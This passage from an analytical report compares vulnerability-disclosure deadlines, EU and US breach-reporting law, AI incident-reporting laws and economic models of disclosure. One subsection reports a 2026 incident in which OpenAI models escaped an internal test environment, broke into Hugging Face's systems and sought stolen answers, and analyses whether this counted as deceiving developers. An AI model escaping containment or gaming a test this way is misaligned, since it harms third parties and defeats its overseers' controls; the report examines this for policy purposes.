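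Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about severity. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Project Zero argues that severity affects what a flaw does to users but not how likely attackers are to discover it, so a vendor's severity rating doesn't change the deadline. Anthropic gives less serious flaws 15 more days and generally accepts the maintainer's view when they disagree about severity, which gives the maintainer some control over the deadline. If Anthropic has credible evidence of active exploitation, a seven-day target applies whatever the rating.

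Project Zero's argument is incomplete because the expected harm from a secret flaw depends on its impact as well as on the chance that someone finds it. But a more severe flaw also does more harm if its details come out before a fix, so it isn't obvious that severity should make the disclosure deadline earlier or later.

The case for setting deadlines by severity is stronger when maintainers have more reports than they can handle, because they can use the different deadlines to decide what to fix first. Project Zero needs this less since, by its own account, it reports only flaws of substantial severity. Anthropic reports many more flaws. Its public dashboard showed 1,596 reports to 281 projects in June 2026, with 97 of the flaws patched, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

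### Can vendors and maintainers keep up?

Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often before settling the schedule. The vendors feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while they were still learning to work faster. They also said that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it might stop trying.

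Phasing in the change over more than a year partly addresses the fear of a sudden switch. The complaint about priorities is harder to answer. Project Zero had heard it before, and replied that vendors would rank flaws by overall impact once more researchers set deadlines. That may happen if vendors hire more people. If they don't, they will just have more deadlines, and may still fix a minor flaw due tomorrow before a serious one due next month. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that the vendors' objection was fair, but that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

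Volunteers who maintain open-source software may be even less able to adjust. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero answered that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw the team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

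Project Zero's public list supports her view, though the sample is small. It shows five fixed flaws in the Linux kernel, including the one that took 31 days, and four in FreeType, a library for displaying fonts. Large companies were often slower. Samsung's fixes took between 36 and 94 days, and those of Imagination, which designs graphics processors, took between 84 and 101. On this evidence, a 30-day deadline will be hardest for companies whose fixes must pass through hardware and phone makers. The list is weak evidence about volunteers who receive hundreds of reports, since Project Zero sends each project only a few and often suggests a patch.

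### OpenAI's opposite conclusion

OpenAI also based its open-ended policy on a prediction, made when it announced the policy in June 2025, that its models would find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might need "deeper collaboration and more time to resolve sustainably".

OpenAI was forecasting how long repairs take, while Project Zero and Anthropic were forecasting how long flaws stay secret. Both forecasts could be right, in which case some flaws would stay unfixed for months while attackers already knew of them, and continued secrecy would mainly keep users uninformed. OpenAI could still publish if it had credible evidence of exploitation, but a stealthy attacker may leave none. A fixed deadline requires publication even if no one has detected an attack.

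OpenAI usually publishes only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It may inform national cybersecurity agencies or the public without consent, for example when it thinks the recipient is unlikely to act or when it needs to protect its own property.

### The policies side by side

In the table, "none" means the policy rejects or omits the term, and a dash means the point is left open. The Zero Day Initiative's terms are as of August 2022.

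| Policy | Clock starts | Length | Extension | Active exploitation | Soak time | Effect of severity | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC receives the report | 45 days | In extenuating circumstances | Can move the date | – | – | CERT/CC |
| Zero Day Initiative | Report to vendor | 120 days; 30, 60 or 90 after a failed patch | – | Likely exploitation shortens the window after a failed patch | – | Helps set the length after a failed patch | Zero Day Initiative |
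| Linux distributions list | Report to the list | At most 14 days, preferably under 7 | None | – | – | – | Reporter, within the list's limit |
| Linux kernel security team | Report to the team | About 7 days in older documentation; none for AI-assisted reports since May 2026 | Up to a few weeks in older documentation | – | – | – | The team |
| GNOME | Report to GNOME | 30 days or the fix, whichever is first | – | – | None | – | GNOME's security tracker |
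| OpenAI | No clock | None | Not needed | May publish | None | A dispute over severity may lead to publication | Usually the vendor, by consent; otherwise OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Report to vendor | 30 or 45 days or the patch, whichever is first | 14 days on request; more in extenuating circumstances | 7 days, plus 7 on request | 30 days | 30 days for high and critical, 45 for others | Anthropic; the maintainer's severity rating usually stands |
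| Project Zero, from November 2026 | Report to vendor | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | None, except rarely for hardware | 7 days, under a separate policy | None | None | Project Zero |

### One flaw, several publication dates

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on 4 January 2027 and the vendor releases a patch on 20 January. Anthropic's policy aims for publication after 30 days "or after a patch is released, whichever comes first", so the first details are due on 20 January. Full technical details follow 30 days later, on about 19 February. Without a patch, the 30-day window would have run until 3 February, or 17 February with an extension.

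Project Zero would publish on 4 April, assuming the deadline in force on the day of the report applies, as it did when the rule changed in 2020. The table also shows the older rules and a second case, in which no patch is ever released.

| Rule | Patch on 20 January | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new | First details 20 January, full details about 19 February | 3 February, or 17 February if extended |
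| Anthropic, old | Full details about 6 March | 4 April |
| Project Zero, 90+30 | 19 February | 4 April |
| Project Zero, Full 90 | 4 April | 4 April |
| GNOME | 20 January | 3 February |

Under Full 90, the patch does not change Project Zero's publication date. For a vendor that needs 16 days to patch, the new rule delays publication by more than six weeks compared with 90+30. If the same thing happened a year later, under Full 30, Project Zero would publish on 3 February 2028, about two weeks before Anthropic released its full details.

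Anthropic's policy distinguishes "details" from "full technical details" but defines neither, so an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic should publish on 20 January. The policy also doesn't specify whether the seven days for an actively exploited flaw run from the report or from the discovery of the attacks. If Anthropic learned of attacks on 15 January, the target could be 22 January, counting from the discovery, or 11 January, counting from the report, which would already have passed.

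### What the wording commits an organisation to

Under the 90+30 rule, Project Zero told the vendor in every report that, without a timely fix, the report "will become public at the deadline". The word "may" appeared only where the team had a choice, as with the grace period, and the policy capped the extra time.

Anthropic says it will "aim to" share details by the relevant date unless it determines there is a compelling security reason not to. It may also deviate "for various reasons, including the following", so its list of exceptions is not exhaustive. In "extenuating circumstances", such as a flaw that is exceptionally complex to fix, it reserves the right to adjust the deadline. It promises to announce any change and give the reason, but only "as appropriate". If 3 February passed with no patch and no publication, Anthropic would have missed its target, but an outsider would struggle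 to show that it had broken its policy. A long, unexplained silence would be easier to criticise.

Anthropic's announcement of the new timelines is worded more firmly than the policy. Anthropic writes in the announcement that it "will wait 30 days" after a patch, but the wording in the policy is "would generally wait 30 days". It also calls its old 90-day limit a deadline and concedes that some serious reports had exceeded it, and that it gave maintainers another 30 days for those. Having called the limit a deadline and admitted to missing it, Anthropic is in a weak position to argue later that it was only an aim.

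Project Zero's remaining exceptions mostly depend on events, such as someone else publishing the details or a vendor asking for publication. Anthropic's exception for "exceptional remediation complexity" depends on Anthropic's own judgement. Strict wording also has a drawback, because cases eventually arise that the rule does not cover. Project Zero handled such cases with its ten extensions, and it has kept an informal exception for hardware. Those departures are tolerable because Project Zero publicly listed them and how long each one lasted.

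OpenAI can't be late under its outbound policy. It would also be hard to show that it had published too early, because consent is only the usual practice, the exceptions are broad, and OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from the whole policy. A vendor that shares information expecting secrecy therefore has little more to rely on than a user waiting for publication.

A firmly worded policy can also let the organisation that wrote it control when disclosure happens. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises to automatically publish outsiders' reports of flaws in its own products if they are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn a reward of at least $10,000. Publication must wait at least 30 days after Google fixes the flaw and at least seven days after it issues the reward. The promise isn't qualified by words such as "aim to", but the 30-day wait starts only when Google fixes the flaw,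 so Google never has to publish a report of a flaw it leaves unfixed. The person who found the flaw can still publish independently, and Google asks only for reasonable advance notice.

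## What the law allows to be delayed, and when lateness is punished

Some disclosure laws require a company to get outside permission before it delays disclosure. Most disclosure laws set a deadline for telling a regulator, but fewer set one for telling the public, so a company can report to the regulator on time without telling its customers.

### Delay in European market law

The EU's most detailed rule on delayed disclosure applies to stock markets. Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) requires an *issuer*, a company whose securities trade on a market, to publish *inside information* about itself as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to move the price of those securities significantly if published. It can include news of a serious intrusion.

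Article 17(4) lets an issuer delay publication, on its own responsibility, if it meets all of these conditions:

- Publishing immediately would probably prejudice its legitimate interests.
- The information is not "in contrast with" its latest public communication on the same matter.
- It can keep the information confidential.

If confidentiality fails, or a rumour is accurate enough to suggest a leak, the issuer must publish as soon as possible, whatever harm it feared. Immediately after publishing, the issuer must tell the regulator that it delayed and explain in writing how it met the conditions for delay. Member states may instead require the explanation only on request.

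According to *MAR Guidelines on delay in the disclosure of inside information* (2026), a consultation paper by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the grounds for delay should be read narrowly, and an issuer should publish as soon as the justification for delay ends. This is close to the ethical argument that permission to withhold lasts only as long as the reason for it, but Article 17(4) allows delay to protect the issuer's interests. For example, ESMA proposes letting an issuer withhold the terms of a contract it has won while it bids for a similar one. Lost business would not justify withholding a safety finding. The procedure is still a good model for safety information, because a leak ends the delay and the issuer has to account for the delay afterwards.

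An ordinary issuer decides for itself whether it may delay disclosure, and the regulator sees its reasoning only later. Under Article 17(5), a bank or other financial institution may delay disclosure when publication could undermine the financial system, but only with the regulator's consent. The regulator must then check at least weekly whether the conditions still hold. If the regulator refuses consent, the institution must publish immediately.

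The condition about earlier communications is new. Until 5 June 2026, the test was whether the delay was likely to mislead the public. Suppose an issuer announces in May that intruders took no customer data, then discovers in June that they did. Under the new test, it can't delay disclosure, because the discovery contradicts the announcement. If it had said nothing in May, this condition wouldn't prevent a delay, because there would be no announcement to contradict, whereas the old test would still have required it to consider whether its silence misled investors.

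A company may therefore gain room to delay by saying less. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU MAR has moved on* (2026) says that the more often and more informally an issuer communicates, the less it can delay, since even social media posts count. The detailed list of contradictory situations is in a regulation that took effect on 19 July 2026, according to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation* (2026). The United Kingdom kept the old test.

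ESMA also proposed listing cyberattacks as a case where an issuer may need time to collect facts. The issuer must have objective and verifiable grounds for needing that time, and must publish once the market can properly assess the event, even if some details are still missing. ESMA expected to publish final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

According to UK Financial Conduct Authority figures reported by A&O Shearman, the average delay in disclosing inside information between April 2022 and March 2024 was 35 days, and more than 60 for mergers and acquisitions. Only 18% of issuers notified the regulator of any delay, down from 25% in the previous period, and 43 issuers notified it at least seven days late. A&O Shearman thinks issuers have become less sure when information counts as inside information. The figures can't show how many issuers delayed without ever telling the regulator,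 which is the main weakness of relying on companies to report their own delays.

### Four business days in the United States

A US-listed company that suffers a material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, must disclose it publicly under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company must file within four business days after it determines that the incident is material. So that companies can't extend the deadline by putting off that decision, the rule also requires them to make it without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

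The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. It may leave out technical details of its response or its vulnerabilities if disclosing them would impede the repair. The ethical argument supports this kind of partial suspension, which tells investors about the incident without showing attackers how to repeat it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) notes that if the company lacks required information when it files, it must amend the form within four business days of obtaining that information.

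The whole notice can be delayed only if the Attorney General determines in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The initial delay is at most 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. A final extension of up to 60 days is possible in extraordinary circumstances involving national security.

According to SEC staff guidance reproduced by the law firm Hunton, a company that requests a delay must still file within the four days if the Attorney General declines the request or doesn't answer in time. The Justice Department tells companies that want a delay to contact the FBI immediately.

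At least one company has obtained a delay under the exception, although SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2023) objected when the rule was adopted that getting approval within four days would be "quite a feat" and would delay disclosure by only 30 days. AT&T disclosed in July 2024 that intruders had copied call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers. According to its filing, it had learned of the theft in April, and the Justice Department had found a delay warranted on 9 May and again on 5 June. The exception is therefore usable, at least by a very large company whose breach interests the government.

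The rule's future is uncertain. Industry associations have petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 (*Joint Petition for Rulemaking*). In January 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins requested comments on the related standing disclosures about cybersecurity risk. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that five banking and business associations responded by repeating the request to rescind Item 1.05. They want to return to a principles-based approach, under which companies disclose material incidents without a dedicated rule. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of the SEC's non-financial disclosure rules, still under way in November. If the SEC rescinded Item 1.05, investors could still complain that a company had misled them, but they could no longer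 hold it to a four-day deadline.

### Hours instead of days: European security and privacy law

Before September 2026, companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities under voluntary arrangements (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has since made some of this disclosure a legal duty for manufacturers of connected hardware and software. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, confirms on its page *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act applies.

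A manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

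These reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for that.

The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the problem from any source. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer complaint or a media report is enough, and that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. A flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger the duty. If Project Zero or Anthropic privately reports such a flaw to a manufacturer, the manufacturer does not have to report it to the authorities under these rules until it learns of an attack, so private disclosure windows can run as before.

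Collecting these reports creates its own danger. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act, points out that together they form a constantly updated register of the most dangerous unfixed flaws in Europe, which attackers would want to read. The CSIRT that receives a report normally passes it without delay to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is sold. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) specifies when the receiving CSIRT may hold a report back.

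If the problem is the sensitivity of the information, the risk of passing it on must outweigh the security benefit, and restrictions on how the recipients handle it must not be enough to reduce that risk. One of four circumstances must also apply, and each comes with its own end:

| Why the CSIRT may wait | When it must pass the report on |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other mitigation within 72 hours | When the 72 hours pass without one |
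| The report contains enough to build an exploit | When an effective mitigation is available |
| A partial report is enough for the other CSIRTs to protect users | When an effective mitigation is available, in full |
| The CSIRT is the intermediary in a coordinated disclosure | When delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent |

The 72-hour rule is the best designed of the four, because a manufacturer cannot extend the secrecy by repeatedly promising a fix. The rule for reports that would help build an exploit has no such limit. It allows a delay until a mitigation is available, which may never happen, though any delay must still be "strictly necessary".

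A CSIRT may also withhold a report from a counterpart that can't keep it confidential, for instance because intruders have compromised its systems, until the counterpart has dealt with the problem. The CSIRT may stop using the shared reporting platform for the same reason.

Whenever a CSIRT delays on these grounds, it must immediately tell ENISA about the delay, the reason for it, and when it intends to pass the report on. ENISA normally sees the full report. In particularly exceptional cases, it learns only that a notification was made and that security grounds were invoked, along with general information about the product and the exploit. The secret therefore stays shallow among the authorities, in Pozen's terms, but these rules set no date for telling the public.

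From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. In duly justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had the chance to install the patch. This gives soak time a legal basis, but the Act does not specify how many days it may last.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, whatever product was involved. Under Article 33, an organisation must notify the data-protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A notification made after 72 hours must give the reasons for the delay. The organisation can supply information in phases, and it must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

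Article 34 of the GDPR also requires organisations to tell affected people about a breach without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Organisations can skip this if, for example, encryption makes the stolen data unreadable. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting to the regulator from 72 to 96 hours and requiring those reports only for high-risk breaches.

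Under these deadlines, regulators can learn of an incident well before the public does. Suppose a US-listed software maker learns at 9:00 on Monday 7 June 2027 that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product and have taken European customers' data. Its early warning under the CRA is due by 9:00 on Tuesday, and the fuller CRA notification and the GDPR notification are due by 9:00 on Thursday. If it decides on Wednesday that the incident is material, it must inform investors by Tuesday 15 June. The Attorney General's extensions could move that date to as late as 13 October. The company would still have to warn customers at high risk without undue delay, so the news would probably spread sooner.

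### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency.

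These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office is to publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Readers may learn that a certain kind of incident happened but not which company had it, so they can't check whether that company's public statements were complete.

SB 53 is stricter about safety documents. A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. They must publish a safety framework too, and if they materially change it, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. One of these companies may therefore break the law by publishing a safety document weeks after the model, which elsewhere might only violate a voluntary commitment.

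New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will shorten the period for incident reports to 72 hours. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must also update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

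The Code also allows a short delay for safety reports, which signatories normally give the AI Office by the time they release a model in the EU. A signatory may take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

| Law | Who hears first | Deadline | What the public receives |
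|---|---|---|---|
| MAR, Article 17 | The public | As soon as possible, unless the conditions for delay hold | The inside information |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The public | Four business days after a finding of materiality | A notice, with later amendments |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Data-protection regulator | 72 hours where feasible | Notice to the people affected, if their risk is high |
| Cyber Resilience Act | National CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Notice to users; from December 2027, details of fixed flaws |
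| SB 53, incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary |
| RAISE Act, incidents | New York state office | 72 hours, from January 2027 | – |
| EU Code of Practice, incidents | AI Office | Two to 15 days | – |

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion may not have been reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies told the public within days. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that state AI law may not have required OpenAI to report anything.

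Their argument depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The intrusion caused no such harm. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and an incident must meet all three elements of that category to qualify.

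- **Deception:** The models bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. That could be deception, or they could simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour:** The intrusion happened during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so they think the incident arguably meets this element.
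- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** They consider this the hardest to satisfy. The financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt, which leaves the incident a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the laws are about.

The argument on catastrophic risk is open to challenge. The element depends on what an incident demonstrates, so a model that escapes its test environment and attacks a stranger without instructions might well demonstrate an increased risk even if the attack did little damage. But Arnold and Llerena claim only that the duty is uncertain, which is enough to support their main criticism that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it. The report is supposed to start that investigation, but the developer doesn't owe a report until it knows the result.

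Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena say it would have lacked details such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. Where fast reporting would interfere with the response, they suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the incident is over. They think most incidents like this one could have a longer deadline, because only the most severe need a rapid response from the police or other agencies.

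A wider definition would bring in more reports, many of them trivial. Its proponents answer that the current duties are light enough to extend to more incidents, and that regulators should have the power to narrow the categories as they learn which ones matter.

The EU Code may come closer to covering the case. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is killed or injured. It is less clear whether the Code covers a test in which one of the models was unreleased. Even if it does, the report would have gone to the AI Office, and the public would still have depended on what the two companies chose to say.

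### Redactions and trade secrets

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers then know that something is missing and roughly why, and the original text is still there as evidence if a dispute arises.

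The law does not require a developer to restore a redacted passage once the reason for redacting it no longer applies. For example, a developer that redacts the description of a weakness can keep it hidden after fixing the weakness.

A trade secret has no natural end, since it may stay valuable for as long as competitors don't know it. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised the bills then before legislators in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois on this ground. Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value. Hattingh gives the example of a new safety test that a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not then judge whether the test was any good.

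Companies might also claim trade secrecy for passages that are only embarrassing. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, and until then the passage stays redacted. In the drafts that Hattingh reviewed, officials in every state except California could ask for the unredacted document but did not have to, and the bills did not specify what officials could do with it.

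Hattingh proposes that developers should not be able to redact a trade secret if the public needs that information in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. Developers would also submit their redactions to the state attorney general, who could contest them. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge. SB 53 as enacted has no public-interest exception of the kind Hattingh proposes.

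Lawmakers have a constitutional reason to settle this early. US courts treat trade secrets as property, so a law that forces a company to reveal them can amount to a *taking*, for which the government owes compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the outcome depended on what the company could reasonably expect. The Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted after the law had changed and the promise no longer applied. Hattingh fears that years of unchallenged redactions would give AI companies a similar expectation, and that a later legislature would struggle to require more disclosure.

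Hattingh's objection is a prediction about how companies will behave, made before any of these laws was in force. Developers also have a fair interest in keeping competitors from copying their methods, and they might put less in a safety document if every detail could be exposed. But Hattingh's exception still protects most trade secrets, because it applies only to those the public needs in order to understand the risk.

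### Penalties for concealment and for lateness

The best-known prosecution over a concealed data breach is that of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. In November 2016, intruders told Uber they had copied its data, including records of about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's security because of a 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency days earlier.

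Uber paid the intruders $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws privately. The intruders signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber told the public about the breach a year later, under a new chief executive.

Patrick Lucas Austin recounts in *Whose data breach is it anyway?* that a jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and failing to report a felony. A judge later sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, he argued that the agreements had authorised the intruders' access after the fact, so there was no felony to report. A federal appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025.

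Paying for a flaw report and keeping it private is ordinary coordinated disclosure, and Sullivan's conviction doesn't threaten it. He used the same arrangement to hide a data theft from an agency that was investigating his company. A bug bounty justifies keeping a flaw secret until someone fixes it, but not hiding that intruders have already taken people's data.

Some security professionals worry about the effects of personal liability. Nick Bradley, a security consultant at IBM, told Austin that he believes in personal liability but that companies should not make scapegoats of their security chiefs. The concern is fair where a security chief has little say over what the company publishes, but the case against Sullivan was about his own part in the concealment.

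In October 2024, the SEC settled with four technology companies over what they had told investors about intrusions connected with the compromise of SolarWinds, a maker of network software. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers took gigabytes of data |
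| Avaya | $1 million | It mentioned access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It knew of the intrusion but described it and the risks in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of code the attackers had taken, or how many encrypted credentials |

The SEC penalised these companies for misleading investors, not for missing a deadline. The intrusions took place before Item 1.05 existed, and at least two of the companies had published something about them. Companies can evidently be punished for disclosing too little as well as for disclosing late. Peirce and another commissioner, Mark Uyeda, dissented, accusing the majority of second-guessing the companies with hindsight. In November 2025, the SEC dropped the rest of its lawsuit against SolarWinds.

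A May 2024 settlement is a clearer case of punishment for lateness. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, paid $10 million after the SEC found that it had failed to report an intrusion promptly. The rules for exchanges required its subsidiaries to contact the SEC immediately and send an update within 24 hours, unless they immediately concluded that the effect was negligible. The company took four days to reach that conclusion. It still had to pay, because the SEC was entitled to hear about the intrusion while nobody yet knew how serious it was. Arnold and Llerena want AI law to work in much the same way.

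The newer laws set maximum penalties whose effect will vary greatly with a company's size. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Breaching the GDPR's notification duties can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act sets the maximum at €15 million or 2.5% for manufacturers that fail to report, but its article on fines applies only from 11 December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty began.

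## Formal models of how long to keep a flaw secret

The disclosure deadlines in policies and laws mostly come from experience and compromise. Economists have tried to derive them instead by modeling each party's losses while a flaw is secret and after it becomes public, then finding the waiting period that minimizes the total. These models can't produce a number of days without measured inputs, such as how often attackers rediscover a flaw. They are more useful for identifying which inputs matter and whether a change in one of them should lengthen or shorten the wait.

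### A deadline as a charge on the vendor

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives the standard economic argument for deadlines. In its model, a *social planner*, who counts everybody's costs equally and is meant to represent bodies such as CERT/CC, sets how long the flaw stays secret. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, while working slowly leaves users exposed to any attacker who finds the flaw in the meantime. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, through lost sales or damage to its reputation, so it typically patches later than would be best for society.

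Publishing a flaw raises the losses it causes, including those the vendor bears. The planner can therefore shorten the secret period to make the vendor release a patch sooner. In some cases, the vendor releases it exactly when the period ends.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, producing a patch in *d* days costs the vendor K/d, and secret attacks cost users *a* per day until the patch arrives. The total cost, K/d + ad, is lowest when d = √(K/a), which is 45 days in this example. If the vendor bears only a quarter of the users' losses, it minimises K/d + ad/4 instead and takes 90 days.

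Now suppose that publishing the flaw without a patch would raise users' losses from *a* to 4*a* per day. The vendor's quarter share would then be *a* per day, equal to society's total daily loss before publication. Given a 45-day deadline, the vendor has no reason to finish early, and finishing late would cost it more than it saved. It therefore finishes on day 45, and nobody has to publish an unpatched flaw.

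If publication only doubled the losses, a deadline would put less pressure on the vendor. The vendor would finish on about day 64 even if the planner published on day 45, and users would face the higher losses for 19 days. The best deadline would then be day 64, because any earlier date would expose users without speeding up the patch. A vendor that bore none of the losses would ignore every deadline. Much of the argument over deadlines therefore depends on how much a vendor suffers when its users are attacked, which probably varies widely between a large company with demanding customers and a volunteer project with none.

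Arora, Telang and Xu also let the vendor choose how good the patch is. In their model, a longer secret period does not always lead to a better patch, although vendors often object that a short deadline produces a rushed patch that users hesitate to install.

In another extension, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature. Publication does less damage when such workarounds exist, so the planner shortens the secrecy period. But the shorter period may leave users who can't apply the workaround worse off, and their added losses can raise the total cost. This complicates the argument that publication empowers users, since it may empower skilled system administrators at the expense of other users.

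### Whether the threat is what produces the patch

*Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2007) gives a less favorable account of deadlines. It models a coordinator who sets the secret period, a vendor who decides whether to develop a patch, and users who differ in what an attack or a repair would cost them. The best policy depends on the risk before and after disclosure, the users' costs, and the vendor's incentive to write a patch.

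Cavusoglu and colleagues found that the best policy of this kind always leads a single vendor to release a patch, which some other disclosure policies do not. They did not attribute this to the threat of publication, because a vendor with no time limit may also release a patch. This conflicts less than it seems to with Arora, Telang and Xu, because Cavusoglu and colleagues were mainly asking whether a patch appears at all. A vendor may have enough reason to write one eventually and still take longer than society would like.

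Their results change when several vendors share the flaw, for example because their products include the same code. The coordinator can no longer be sure that every vendor will release a patch. When the best policy does get a patch from every vendor, the deadline falls between the shortest and longest deadlines the coordinator would have set for them individually. Setting the deadline to suit only the slowest vendor would leave the faster vendors' customers exposed for longer than necessary.

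Cavusoglu and colleagues also examined schemes that warn selected users before a patch exists, and found that these do not necessarily make society better off. This gives some support to Schneier's complaint about CERT's paying subscribers, although some early warnings could still help.

### When a vendor finds the flaw itself

Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security*, considered a company that discovers a flaw in software it has already sold. It can either stay silent or announce the flaw and issue an update. The announcement protects only customers who install the update, and it helps attackers work out how to attack the rest. Installing an update takes time and effort, so customers who would lose little from an attack may not bother.

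Suppose that installing an update costs nothing, that 70% of customers would install it, and that attackers would certainly reach the other 30% after an announcement. If the company stays silent, attackers would reach all customers, but only if they found the flaw on their own. Announcing does less harm when the chance of them finding it is above 30%. If only 40% of customers would install the update, that chance would have to be above 60%.

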